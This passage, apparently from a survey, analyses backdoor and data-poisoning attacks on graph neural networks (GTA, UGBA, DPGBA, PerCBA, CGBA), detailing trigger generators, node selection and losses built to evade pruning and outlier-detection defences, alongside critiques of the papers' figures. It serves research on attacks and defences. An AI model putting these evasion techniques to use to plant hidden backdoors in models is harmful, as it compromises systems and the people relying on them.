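This shortcut ignores the part of the gradient that comes from the generator's effect on what the surrogate will learn from the triggers. In the earlier averaging example, a host with two neighbours and three trigger nodes of strength $s$ has a score of $-1 + sw/2$. If the surrogate has not yet learned anything about the second feature, $w$ is zero and the score is $-1$ for any $s$, so the shortcut gives the generator no gradient towards a stronger trigger.

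After one training step on a poisoned node, with a learning rate of 1, $w$ rises to 0.37 and the score becomes $-0.82$ if $s = 1$, while $w$ rises to 0.73 and the score becomes $-0.27$ if $s = 2$. The stronger trigger turns out to be better because the surrogate learned more from it.

GTA accounts for this by computing the generator's gradient at the weights the model would have after one more training step, $\theta - \xi\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, \omega)$, where $\xi$ is the step size. This requires second derivatives, which GTA estimates by comparing gradients at two nearby points. The estimated weights can drift from those of a properly trained model, so GTA periodically replaces them with fully trained ones, for example every 20 iterations.

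The simpler method of Dai and colleagues mostly avoids the problem in the example because it trains the surrogate first, so $w$ is already above zero when it updates the generator. Later attacks have largely kept this method. BA-Logic, the 2026 attack by Zhang and colleagues that leaves labels unchanged, uses the same inner steps and simplified gradient.

### Why the trigger can work on another model

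A trigger tuned on a surrogate can work on a different model because the victim model trains on the trigger and its weights adjust to it. The trigger only needs to be a pattern that other GNNs can also learn easily, which is plausible because they all combine a node's features with those of its neighbours.

The table shows GTA's ASR against the three victim architectures used by Dai and colleagues, with no defence. GTA was tuned on their GCN surrogate and given their usual budgets of 10 to 160 poisoned nodes. The table includes the standard deviation over five runs where it exceeded ten points.

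| Graph | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.9% | 99.5% | 72.3% ± 27.7 |
| Pubmed | 92.8% | 92.7% | 91.2% |
| Flickr | 99.9% | 99.7% | 66.2% ± 34.9 |
| OGB-arxiv | 75.2% | 55.5% | 94.3% |

The triggers transfer between architectures, but not predictably. On Cora and Flickr, the results against the GAT varied greatly from run to run. On OGB-arxiv, the attack worked better against the GAT than against the GCN, even though the surrogate was also a GCN.

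GTA transferred less well in an earlier test on whole graphs. In *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack*, Yang, De Vel and colleagues (2022) objected that GTA needs full control of the victim's model, and tested it with an attacker who could only poison data. They also used a GCN surrogate, and they added five-node triggers to 5% of the training graphs. On WinMal, a dataset of call graphs from Windows programs, GTA succeeded 16% of the time against GraphSAGE, while a fixed random trigger succeeded 58%. Xi and colleagues had reported 100% for GTA on the same dataset, also against GraphSAGE, but in their test the attacker supplied the model.

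Control of the model probably explains much of this gap, although the two experiments also differed in trigger size and training. GTA did better than the fixed trigger on most of the other datasets and architectures that Yang, De Vel and colleagues tested. Many of the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 30 or 40 graphs, so differences of ten points mean little, but the difference on WinMal is too large to be explained by small test sets.

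### The original results on nodes

Xi and colleagues tested GTA for node classification on two graphs. The Bitcoin graph has 5,664 transactions and 19,274 edges, and the model classifies each transaction as legitimate or illicit. The Facebook graph has 12,539 pages and 108,742 edges, and the model assigns each page to one of four categories. Before the attack, the victim models were 96.3% accurate on Bitcoin, using a GAT, and 83.8% accurate on Facebook, using GraphSAGE. The target was the smallest category in each graph.

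The setting was transductive, with 20% of the nodes labelled, and the attacker had access to the classifier. The attacker replaced 100 randomly chosen subgraphs with six-node triggers that could change 10% of each node's features. The ASR counts every unlabelled node that the trigger can influence, which for a GNN with k layers means every unlabelled node within k steps of the trigger. Changing the categories of all these nodes is harder than changing the category of a single host, so the results are not comparable with the ASRs from later papers.

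Both comparison attacks learn a trigger and then use that same trigger for every input. The simpler attack connects all trigger nodes to each other and learns one feature vector for all of them. The other learns the edges and a separate feature vector for each node.

| Trigger | Bitcoin: ASR | Bitcoin: accuracy lost | Facebook: ASR | Facebook: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, one learned feature vector | 52.1% | 0.9 points | 42.6% | 4.0 points |
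| Fixed, learned edges and features | 68.6% | 1.2 points | 59.6% | 2.9 points |
| GTA | 89.7% | 0.9 points | 69.1% | 2.4 points |

This comparison helps to separate the effect of learning a trigger from that of adapting it to the host. Learning a more detailed fixed trigger added about 17 points on each graph. Adapting the trigger to its location added another 21 on Bitcoin but only 9.5 on Facebook. Part of GTA's lead over random triggers such as SBA's must therefore come from optimising the trigger, which is also possible with a fixed trigger.

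Xi and colleagues suggest that GTA did worse on Facebook because the features there are all 0 or 1, which leaves less room for fine adjustments. On Bitcoin, raising the share of features that the trigger could change from 1% to 50% increased the ASR by 15 points. Making the trigger larger helped only up to a point, because a larger trigger also reaches more nodes that it must convert.

### Fixed and adaptive triggers compared

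Dai and colleagues varied the number of poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, and their results show GTA's advantage over random fixed triggers more directly. Attacking GraphSAGE, GTA reached an ASR of 37.4% with 80 poisoned nodes, 62.4% with 240, 72.4% with 400, 82.7% with 800 and 94.8% with 2,400. By interpolation, SBA-Gen needs about three to five times as many poisoned nodes as GTA to reach a given ASR between 62% and 83%.

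However, GraphSAGE was the most resistant of the three architectures on this graph. GTA reached 94.3% against the GAT with 160 poisoned nodes, about the same as it reached against GraphSAGE with 2,400. The number of poisoned nodes an attack needs can therefore differ greatly between victim models.

The table compares the two kinds of trigger on OGB-arxiv, where each node has 128 features. The generator's size is an estimate based on the settings Dai and colleagues give for their own generator.

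| | Fixed trigger | Adaptive generator |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker stores | Three feature vectors (384 numbers) and up to three edges | A network with roughly 17,000 weights |
| Work for each attacked node | Copy the trigger | Run the network once, about 0.002 seconds |
| Poisoned nodes for 83% ASR against GraphSAGE | About 2,250 (SBA-Gen, interpolated) | 800 (GTA) |
| Strength on different hosts | The same for all | Can vary with the host |
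| Repetition | Exact copies | Copies are avoidable, but GTA's loss doesn't penalise them |
| Preparation | Almost none for a random trigger | 38 seconds of training on one GPU (GTA) |

A trigger generator does not need too much computation to be practical. Fixed triggers also save less computation than it seems, because a learned fixed trigger needs a surrogate model and training too.

The benefit of adjusting the trigger's strength depends on the generator's inputs. An ideal generator would give a well-connected host a stronger trigger than a host with few neighbours. But the generator of Dai and colleagues receives only the host's features, so it can't distinguish two such hosts with the same features. GTA's attention network also uses the neighbours' features, but a weighted average of these reveals little about how many neighbours there are. The generator can more easily adapt to a host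 whose own features strongly indicate its true category.

Adaptive triggers are not necessarily very different from each other either. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, a 2020 paper on images, trained a generator with a similar purpose. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports that its output settles into one uniform trigger unless the loss includes a term for diversity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert}{\lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert}$$

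This term becomes large when two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ receive nearly the same trigger. GTA has no such term, and a uniform trigger may even be easier for the victim model to learn. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) bases its defence on the excessive similarity of triggers and tests it against several attacks, including GTA.

Even so, GTA's triggers varied enough to evade one early detector. Xi and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse, which looks for the smallest change that would move inputs into each category. A backdoor should make this change unusually small for the target category. On a model that classifies molecules, the method gave a clear signal for both kinds of learned fixed trigger, but the results for GTA resembled those for a clean model, probably because no single change works for all graphs. Simpler defenses can still succeed. On node classification,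 GTA's ASR collapses when a defender cuts the edges between dissimilar nodes.

### Generators since GTA

GTA remains a standard test for new defences, including the one that Pan and Chen proposed in 2026. Attacks on other kinds of models have also adopted its combination of a generator and a surrogate. STAG, the attack in *Trojaning the Alignment*, targets graph foundation models, which learn from graphs and text together. It alternates between updating a surrogate and a trigger generator, as GTA does, and then optimises a text prompt.

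Graphs with several types of nodes needed a different design. *HeteroBA* (2025) argues that attacks made for graphs with one type rely on relationships too simple for this setting. The attack in *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* was made for graphs with several types, but its triggers are fixed. *HeteroHBA* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, December 2025) introduced an attack with a generator. In one of its graphs, IMDB, the model classifies films as action, comedy or drama, and the trigger is a fake director. The generator computes the director's features from those of the film under attack and chooses which existing nodes, besides the film, the director connects to. To keep it from choosing the same connections every time, Gao and colleagues randomly hide some options and penalise triggers with overlapping connections. They also shift the trigger's features to match the average and spread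 of real directors' features.

They tested three graphs, three architectures and three target categories, one category at a time, and poisoned 5% of the nodes of the type being classified. The ASR ranged from 82.7% to 100% and exceeded 90% in 25 of the 27 combinations. The ASR of the earlier attack with fixed triggers ranged from 0% to 99.6%. The accuracy figures are less convincing. For one architecture on IMDB, the paper reports that the backdoor raised clean accuracy by 15 to 25 points, but the clean model's accuracy was 79.1%, so the largest gain would bring it to about 104%. If the sign is wrong, the attack caused a large and noticeable loss of accuracy.

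Gao and colleagues also designed a defence for these graphs, which divides the nodes of each type into two clusters and cuts off the smaller one if the clusters are far apart. Their attack kept an ASR of at least 81% against it. The results on two of the three graphs were identical with and without the defence, so it probably flagged nothing there. DPGBA and the attack of Dai and colleagues, adapted to these graphs, reached at most 64% under the same defence, but the paper doesn't give their ASRs without it. The defence may have weakened these two attacks, or they may never have worked well on graphs with several node types.

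## Triggers made to resemble their surroundings, 2023 and 2024

GTA trained its generator only to change predictions, and its loss did not penalize triggers that looked out of place. In 2023, Dai and colleagues showed that a defender could easily exploit this. When they used GTA to poison 2,400 nodes of OGB-arxiv and trained GraphSAGE on the resulting graph, the attack succeeded on 94.8% of attacked nodes. Cutting the 10% of edges that joined the least similar nodes reduced the success rate to 1.4% and clean accuracy from 65.6% to 64.5%.

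### Two pruning defences

This defence, called Prune, removes edges between nodes whose features have a cosine similarity below a threshold. Removing about 10% of the edges required a threshold of about 0.1 on Cora, 0.2 on Pubmed, 0.4 on Flickr and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. Prune relies on homophily, meaning that clean edges mostly join similar nodes. GTA's trigger edges had low similarities, so Prune could remove them, and a trigger can no longer affect its host node once the edge between them is gone.

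Prune leaves the false label on the poisoned node. A stricter version, Prune+LD, also discards the labels of the nodes at both ends of each edge it cuts. In the same test, Prune+LD reduced GTA's ASR to 0.04% and SBA-Gen's to 15.3%, about half of SBA-Gen's ASR after Prune alone.

Pruning does more harm than the first result suggests. If each trigger has one link to its host, 2,400 three-node triggers add at most 9,600 edges, so most of the edges that Prune removes from OGB-arxiv belong to the original graph. On an unpoisoned copy of OGB-arxiv, Prune lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 62.2%, though it caused no loss on Pubmed. Dai and colleagues call the effect on accuracy negligible, but an owner who doesn't know whether a graph is poisoned would have to risk a loss like the one on OGB-arxiv.

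In the earlier two-feature example, the cosine between trigger and host was $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$, where $s$ is the trigger's strength. A threshold of 0.8 therefore cuts off every trigger with $s$ above 0.75. At that strength, the model's weight $w$ must exceed 2.7 to flip a node with two neighbours and 10.7 to flip one with twenty. A threshold of 0.1 allows $s$ to reach almost 10, so it barely restricts the attacker here.

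### Choosing which nodes to poison

In response, Dai and colleagues designed the Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack (UGBA) to survive pruning and need fewer poisoned nodes. GTA poisons nodes at random, which can waste the budget on nodes that are nearly alike. UGBA selects nodes that represent many others, on the reasoning that a trigger that works on them will probably work on similar nodes too.

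It first trains a GCN on the labelled nodes and uses it to compute a representation of every unlabelled node. These representations reflect both a node's features and its position in the graph, which clustering on raw features would miss. For each predicted category except the target, the k-means algorithm then sorts the nodes into $K$ clusters. A node $v$ in a cluster with centre $h_c$ receives the score

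$$m(v) = \lVert h_v - h_c \rVert_2 + \lambda \cdot \deg(v)$$

The first term is small for nodes near the centre, which are the most representative. The second term penalises nodes with many edges, because a false label on such a node can affect the model's predictions for its neighbours, and the resulting loss of accuracy might reveal the attack. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

With a budget of $\Delta_P$ poisoned nodes, $C$ categories and $K$ clusters per category, UGBA takes $\Delta_P/((C-1)K)$ nodes from each cluster. Even with one cluster per category, a budget of 10 on Cora allows fewer than two nodes for each of six categories, and a budget of 160 on OGB-arxiv allows about four for each of 39.

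By this reasoning, UGBA should select the nodes with the lowest scores. But the conference paper states, in both its main text and an appendix, that UGBA selects the nodes with the highest. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.05 and a cluster contains one node at distance 0.2 from the centre with three edges, and another at distance 1.5 with forty edges. Their scores are 0.35 and 3.5. Taking the highest would select the second node, which is unrepresentative and well connected, the kind that the penalty is meant to exclude.

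The README that Dai and colleagues published with their code doesn't settle the matter, but the repository includes the selected nodes for each graph, so a reader could check whether those nodes have unusually many edges. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) don't settle it either. In *Backdoor Graph Condensation*, they attack a service that compresses a large graph into a small synthetic one for faster training. They use the same score to find representative nodes, and also write that they take the nodes with the highest scores.

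The wording is probably a mistake that others copied along with the formula. The UGBA paper seems to contain another reversed inequality. It recommends a weight of at most 1 for the similarity constraint, but the values it tested were 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200, and 0 turns the constraint off. Anyone reimplementing UGBA from the paper should try both sorting orders.

### The similarity constraint

UGBA's generator is a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that takes the host's features $x_i$ and ignores the edges around it:

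$$h_i = \text{MLP}(x_i), \qquad X_i = W_f h_i, \qquad A_i = W_a h_i$$

$X_i$ holds the features of the trigger nodes and $A_i$ the edges among them. Let $E_i$ be the set of edges inside the trigger together with the edge that attaches it to the host. The attack requires every one of these edges to join similar nodes:

$$\min_{(u,v)\in E_i} \cos(x_u, x_v) \ge T$$

The edges inside the trigger count as well, because Prune could otherwise take the trigger apart while leaving it attached.

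Gradient descent can't easily enforce a hard requirement like this one, so UGBA replaces it with a penalty known as a hinge loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{v_i \in V}\; \sum_{(u,v) \in E_i} \max\left(0,\; T - \cos(x_u, x_v)\right)$$

With $T = 0.8$, edges with similarities of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5 add 0, 0 and 0.3 to the penalty. The penalty therefore never pushes the generator to make triggers more similar than the threshold requires. The sum covers all nodes in the training graph because the constraint must also hold for hosts that the attacker encounters only after training.

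The full problem adds this penalty to the attack loss of the poisoning version of GTA, written here as $\mathcal{L}_g$:

$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathcal{L}_g\left(\theta^*(\omega), \omega\right) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_c(\omega) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_s(\theta, \omega)$$

Here $\omega$ is the generator, $\theta$ the surrogate, $\mathcal{L}_s$ the surrogate's training loss on the poisoned graph, and $\beta$ the weight of the constraint. Training with the constraint took 41.8 seconds on OGB-arxiv, about four seconds longer than GTA.

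Against a GCN protected by Prune+LD, UGBA needed $T$ above about 0.2 on Pubmed and about 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. These were also the defence's pruning thresholds on those graphs, so an attacker has to guess how strictly the owner will prune. Dai and colleagues suggest setting $T$ from the average similarity of edges in the graph. In their main experiments they used 0.8 on OGB-arxiv and 0.5 on the other graphs.

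They didn't test UGBA against an owner who prunes more than 10% of the edges. On OGB-arxiv, where $T$ is about equal to the pruning threshold, slightly stricter pruning might cut many more triggers. On Cora, the owner would have to raise the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, which would probably also remove far more clean edges.

### UGBA under pruning

The main experiments used three-node triggers and the small budgets given earlier, which range from 10 poisoned nodes on Cora to 160 on OGB-arxiv. The table gives ASRs averaged over three victim models, GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT.

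| Graph | GTA, no defence | GTA, Prune | GTA, Prune+LD | UGBA, no defence | UGBA, Prune | UGBA, Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.3% | 17.6% | 18.4% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% |
| Pubmed | 86.6% | 28.1% | 22.0% | 92.3% | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| Flickr | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.4% | 90.3% | 96.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.6% | 93.1% | 91.0% |

UGBA's average success rate across architectures stays above 90% in every setting, but some individual results are lower. On Flickr with Prune, it reached 99.9% against the GCN and 98.9% against GraphSAGE, but only 72.2% against the GAT, with a standard deviation of 27.5 points. On OGB-arxiv with Prune+LD, it reached 84.6% against GraphSAGE. For both attacks, the reported Pubmed averages without a defence are about five points lower than the averages calculated from the individual architectures' results. These discrepancies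 and weaker results don't change the comparison with GTA, whose score falls under pruning to roughly that of a trigger with no effect.

UGBA also worked against two GNNs designed to tolerate tampered graphs. One of them, GNNGuard, gives less weight to neighbours that differ from the node, so it does not weaken a trigger built to resemble its host. On OGB-arxiv, GNNGuard held two evasion attacks to about 42% success, but UGBA reached 96.9%.

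To find out which parts of UGBA mattered, Dai and colleagues removed the similarity constraint, the node selection, or both, on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv. Without the constraint, the ASR under Prune+LD was far lower. With random nodes in place of selected ones, the ASR was lower and varied more between runs. This is consistent with the comparison of budgets from 80 to 480 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, where UGBA's lead over the other attacks was largest at the smallest budget.

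They also varied the size of the trigger on OGB-arxiv.

| Nodes in the trigger | No defence | Prune | Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 94.4% | 95.1% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 97.8% | 93.8% | 89.0% |

Dai and colleagues write that the ASR rises with trigger size, but it stops rising after two nodes, and with five nodes it is six points below its peak under Prune+LD. The drop may occur because a larger trigger has more edges that must all pass the similarity test.

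### What cosine similarity leaves out

Cosine similarity ignores the magnitude of feature vectors, so a trigger node's vector can point in almost the same direction as its host's and still have values many times larger. Since a GNN adds up the features of a node's neighbours, larger values give the trigger more influence.

In the two-feature example, clean nodes have the features $(-1, 0)$. Multiply the features of the three trigger nodes by $k$, so that they become $(-k, ks)$. The cosine with the host stays at $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$ for any $k$, but the prediction now flips if

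$$3k(sw - 1) > 1 + d$$

With $s = 0.75$, the cosine is 0.8. If training has raised $w$ to 2, the trigger at its original scale, $k = 1$, fails on a host with two neighbours. It succeeds on that host once $k$ exceeds 2, and on a host with twenty neighbours once $k$ exceeds 14. Prune with a threshold of 0.8 does not flag the trigger at any scale. But to succeed on the host with twenty neighbours, the trigger needs feature vectors more than 17 times as long as those of any clean node.

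*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, which shares three of its four authors with the UGBA paper, found something similar in real graphs. In a two-dimensional plot of Pubmed's features, the triggers of both GTA and UGBA lay far from the clean nodes. The paper argues that a victim model memorises unusual triggers more easily, so a generator trained to make the attack succeed tends to produce them unless its loss prevents that.

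Outlier detection (OD) is the defence that exploits this. It uses DOMINANT, a graph autoencoder that compresses each node's features and edges into a short code and then tries to rebuild them. The autoencoder learns to rebuild common kinds of node well but makes larger errors on rare ones. OD trains it on the poisoned graph, removes the 3% of nodes with the largest errors, and trains the classifier on the rest. After training, OD applies the same cut-off to new nodes and any triggers attached to them.

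On Pubmed, outlier detection (OD) reduced the attack success rates of GTA and UGBA from 86.6% and 92.3% to zero, with no loss of clean accuracy. Both rates also fell to zero on the other three graphs.

When Prune disabled a trigger on Pubmed, the ASR stayed above 20%, because some attacked nodes already belonged to the target category. The ASRs of exactly zero in the OD experiments suggest that an attack was counted as a failure whenever its trigger was removed. Low ASRs are therefore hard to compare between the two defences, although both clearly stop GTA.

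OD could also rank many clean nodes above the triggers and still remove every trigger, because its quota was at least twice the number of trigger nodes on every graph. The budgets were 10, 40, 160 and 565 poisoned nodes, with up to three trigger nodes for each poisoned node. Pubmed's training graph, for example, contained up to 120 trigger nodes, while the 3% quota was about 470 nodes.

### A generator trained against a detector

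*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* proposes a defence and then a new attack designed to evade it, the Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack (DPGBA). Outlier detection is common in finance, where it helps uncover money laundering, and the paper argues that a trigger has little practical value if outlier detection catches it.

DPGBA keeps the MLP generator of UGBA and adds a detector, a two-layer GCN that tries to tell trigger nodes from real ones. The two networks train against each other, as in a generative adversarial network, a method first used to produce realistic images. If $f_d$ is the detector's estimate of the probability that a node is real, they compete over

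$$\min_{\omega} \max_{\theta_d}\; \mathcal{L}_D = \sum_{v \in V_s} \log f_d(v) + \sum_{g \in \mathcal{T}_P} \log\left(1 - f_d(g)\right)$$

where $\theta_d$ are the detector's weights, $V_s$ is a set of real nodes and $\mathcal{T}_P$ the set of triggers. Take one real node and one trigger node. A detector that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores $-0.21$. If the generator improves until the detector can only guess, at 0.5 for each, the score falls to $-1.39$. The detector trains for 20 steps for each update of the generator, so that the generator always faces a reasonably good opponent.

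The choice of real nodes for $V_s$ affects whether the triggers survive OD. Clean graphs also contain outliers, such as nodes with very rare features. If the detector learns to classify these as real, the generator can evade it by producing triggers that resemble them, but OD will still remove those triggers along with the genuine outliers.

DPGBA therefore trains the detector only on typical nodes. It runs DOMINANT on the clean graph and keeps the nodes whose reconstruction error is below $\mu + \gamma\delta$, where $\mu$ is the mean error and $\delta$ the standard deviation. The constant $\gamma$ is 1 on Cora and 0.01 on the other graphs, so on those graphs the cut-off is almost exactly the mean.

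The attacker therefore chooses typical nodes with the same autoencoder that the defender uses to find atypical ones. A real attacker might not know which detector the defender has. The paper partly addresses this by testing five other detectors against the same attack on a GCN. The ASR stayed between 90.9% and 98.6% across the four graphs, and DOMINANT was no easier to evade than the others. However, four of the five also use autoencoders, so the test is weaker evidence about detectors that work differently.

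### Helping the model remember a typical trigger

An ordinary-looking trigger is harder for the victim model to learn. With the adversarial game alone, DPGBA's success rate fell short of GTA's and UGBA's. The attack makes up for this with a loss on the surrogate's representations. Let $\tilde z_i$ be the representation of node $i$ with its trigger attached, $z_j$ that of a clean node, and $S$ the cosine similarity:

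$$\mathcal{L}_E = -\sum_{i,j \in V_U} S(\tilde z_i, \tilde z_j) \;-\; \sum_{i \in V_U}\sum_{j \in V_t} \log \frac{S(\tilde z_i, z_j)}{S(\tilde z_i, z_j) + \sum_{k \in V_L \setminus V_t} S(\tilde z_i, z_k)}$$

$V_U$ contains the unlabelled nodes, $V_L$ the labelled ones, and $V_t$ the labelled nodes of the target category. The first sum favours triggers that give different hosts similar representations. Since the hosts differ, this can only happen if the trigger dominates the representation, which gives the model a consistent pattern to associate with the false label. The second sum moves the hosts' representations towards those of real members of the target category and away from those of other nodes.

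For example, if a host with its trigger has a similarity of 0.9 to one member of the target category and 0.3 to each of two other nodes, the fraction is $0.9/1.5 = 0.6$ and the loss is 0.51. If the similarities to the other two fall to 0.1, the loss drops to 0.20. The formula as printed fails when a similarity is negative, which is possible with cosines. Such losses usually take the exponential of each similarity first, and the code may do the same.

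DPGBA also gives more weight to hosts that are harder to attack. It multiplies each host's attack loss by $e^{-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the surrogate assigns to the target category. A host at $p = 0.1$ counts about 2.2 times as much as one at $p = 0.9$. This weighting helps the generator handle unfamiliar hosts, and it replaces UGBA's clustering, since DPGBA picks its poisoned nodes at random.

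The complete objective combines the weighted attack loss $\mathcal{L}_T$ with the two other terms:

$$\min_\omega \max_{\theta_d}\; \mathcal{L}_T + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_D + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_E$$

The surrogate trains on the poisoned graph as before. Here $\beta$ weights the memorisation loss, whereas in UGBA it weights the similarity constraint. In tests on Flickr, raising $\alpha$ made triggers more typical but lowered the ASR when there was no defence, and raising $\beta$ increased that ASR. The paper recommends an $\alpha$ of at least 1 and a $\beta$ close to $\alpha$.

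### DPGBA against outlier detection and pruning

The table shows average ASRs over the three victim architectures.

| Graph | Poisoned nodes | UGBA, no defence | UGBA, OD | DPGBA, no defence | DPGBA, OD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 95.1% | 0% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 92.5% | 0% | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| Flickr | 160 | 94.9% | 0% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 98.2% | 0% | 95.1% | 92.4% |

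OD lowered DPGBA's ASR by at most three points on any graph, and the ASR never fell below 91% for any architecture. Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of an unpoisoned model's. The extra networks raised the training time on OGB-arxiv to about 61 seconds, which is still practical.

Comparisons with the earlier UGBA results need caution because the budget is twice as large on Flickr and more than three times as large on OGB-arxiv. GTA's results on Flickr also match those in the UGBA paper to the decimal for all three architectures, including the standard deviations, even though the budget had supposedly doubled. The newer paper may have reused the old numbers.

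Without the adversarial game, the attack on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv worked about as well as the full version when there was no defence, but OD eliminated almost all the triggers. Removing the memorisation loss lowered the ASR with and without OD. These results support the paper's explanation of what each part does.

A trigger with typical features may not resemble the node it is attached to. A real paper on genetics has ordinary features, but it would look odd among the references of a paper on robotics. SBA-Samp, which copies the features of random real nodes, illustrates the difference. On OGB-arxiv, OD barely reduced its ASR against a GCN, from 35.2% to 34.6%. In the pruning experiment on the same graph, which used more poisoned nodes and GraphSAGE as the victim, Prune cut SBA-Samp's ASR from 61.0% to 8.9%.

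*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* had to add UGBA's similarity loss to DPGBA to evade the Prune defense. The table compares the attacks on Pubmed, with 40 poisoned nodes and a GCN as the victim model. The figure for GTA against Prune comes from Dai and colleagues.

| Attack | No defence | Prune | OD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 88.8% | 28.8% | 0% |
| UGBA | 93.1% | 89.1% | 0% |
| DPGBA | 92.3% | 88.6% (with the similarity loss) | 91.2% |

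The last row appears to combine results from two versions of DPGBA. The OD results printed next to the Prune results are identical on all four graphs to those from the main experiment, which didn't use the similarity loss. So there is good evidence that DPGBA can evade OD and that a modified DPGBA can evade Prune, but these experiments don't test whether one version can evade both at once. That seems plausible, since many real neighbours are both typical and similar to each other, but a third constraint would leave the generator less room to make the trigger effective.

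### Four meanings of "unnoticeable"

Both papers describe their attacks as unnoticeable, but the word covers several different properties. Each of them amounts to passing a particular statistical test.

A small poisoning budget also makes an attack harder to find. UGBA poisons 160 nodes, about 0.1% of OGB-arxiv, so an owner who inspects random nodes will rarely find one. Counting the labels in each category would be a better test. DPGBA adds 565 false labels to one category, and the average category has only about 420 honest labels, so an average category would more than double in size. An owner with a rough idea of how common each category should be might well notice the excess, even if the triggers had typical features and edges that connect similar nodes.

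The oldest requirement is that an attack leave clean accuracy unchanged, which the owner can measure on held-out nodes. UGBA does slightly worse on this than competing attacks. On OGB-arxiv, it lowered clean accuracy from 65.5% to 64.1%, while GTA left it unchanged. But an owner who has never trained on a clean version of the graph has no baseline, and so probably wouldn't notice a drop of this size.

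The other two properties are similarity along edges, which Prune tests, and typical features, which OD tests. Typical features can be defined in different ways. *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022) considered a trigger node unnoticeable if it had about as many features as an average node, and found that such nodes were enough to attack most nodes in the graph. This criterion prevents detection by counting features, but it doesn't ensure that the particular combination of features is plausible.

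A trigger that passes one test can be easier to detect with another. UGBA's constraint sets a minimum similarity but no maximum, and *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* found that triggers are often so similar that a defender can train a detector to remove them from new graphs. DPGBA's memorisation loss has a comparable weakness, because it is designed to make the representations of different hosts alike. Prune and OD would miss this, since both examine only the input graph. A defender can also test the model's behaviour. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024) looks for nodes whose predictions vary most when edges are dropped at random, which can expose a trigger however ordinary its features are.

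## Triggers that leave labels or edges unchanged, 2022 to 2026

UGBA and DPGBA make their trigger nodes look ordinary but still give the poisoned nodes false labels. A reader can see that a genetics paper labelled as robotics is mislabelled, whatever its neighbours are. A simple filter could also find it by training a classifier and flagging nodes whose labels have a very low predicted probability. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to earlier attacks in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*. A clean-label attack avoids the problem by leaving every label unchanged, usually by poisoning only training nodes that already belong to the target category. Turner and colleagues introduced the idea for images in 2018, and Xu and Picek used it to attack whole-graph classification in 2022.

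### Why true labels make the attack harder

A model can fit a false label on a poisoned node only by learning the trigger. If the label is true, the model can already fit it from the node's own features and neighbours, so training does little to teach it the trigger.

In the two-feature example, suppose a host has two neighbours and three trigger nodes of strength 1. The weight $w$ on the trigger's feature starts at zero and must exceed 2 before the trigger can flip an ordinary node. With a learning rate of 1, each training step on one poisoned node raises $w$ by half the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong label. The table shows how many steps this takes if the other weights stay fixed.

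| Poisoned node | Score before the trigger | Steps until $w$ exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False label | $-1$ | 7 |
| True label, model undecided | 0 | 11 |
| True label, typical node | 1 | 23 |
| True label, model confident | 3 | about 140 |

In real training, the other weights change too, and the model becomes more confident about typical nodes, which slows the attack further. Judging from the second row, one remedy is to poison the members of the target category that are hardest for the model to classify, as several clean-label attacks do.

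### Poisoning nodes that have no label

Three papers published between 2023 and 2025 each present their attack as the first clean-label backdoor for node classification. The earliest, *PerCBA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023), poisons 100 unlabelled nodes. The attacker prefers isolated nodes and cuts any links the chosen nodes have. The trigger sets 60 of a node's features to 1. A further perturbation moves the node's hidden representation towards that of a node in the target category.

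The attack computes this perturbation with the victim model's own parameters, which is a much stronger assumption than having a surrogate model. The success rate ranged from 34% for a GCN on Citeseer, a citation graph of 3,327 papers, to 96% for GraphSAGE on DBLP, another citation graph. On Cora it was 60% against a GCN and 90% against GraphSAGE. The rate also varied by target category, from 39% to 79% for the GCN on Cora.

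It is unclear how the poisoned nodes influence training. A GCN's usual loss counts only labelled nodes, and an unlabelled node can affect those only through edges, so an isolated, unlabelled node should have no effect on the weights. PerCBA also adds slight perturbations to all the other unlabelled nodes, most of which have edges, so these may account for part of the attack's success. If the attacked nodes also receive perturbations tuned to the victim model, some of the success is evasion. However, the ASR rose from zero to about 60% as the share of poisoned nodes grew, which suggests that the poisoning matters.

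### Writing the trigger into a node's features

The next two attacks are both called CGBA. *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (Xing, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents the simpler one. The attack finds the target category's training node with the most neighbours, takes its largest feature values, up to 5% of all features, and copies them to the same positions in other training nodes of that category. It needs no surrogate model or optimisation.

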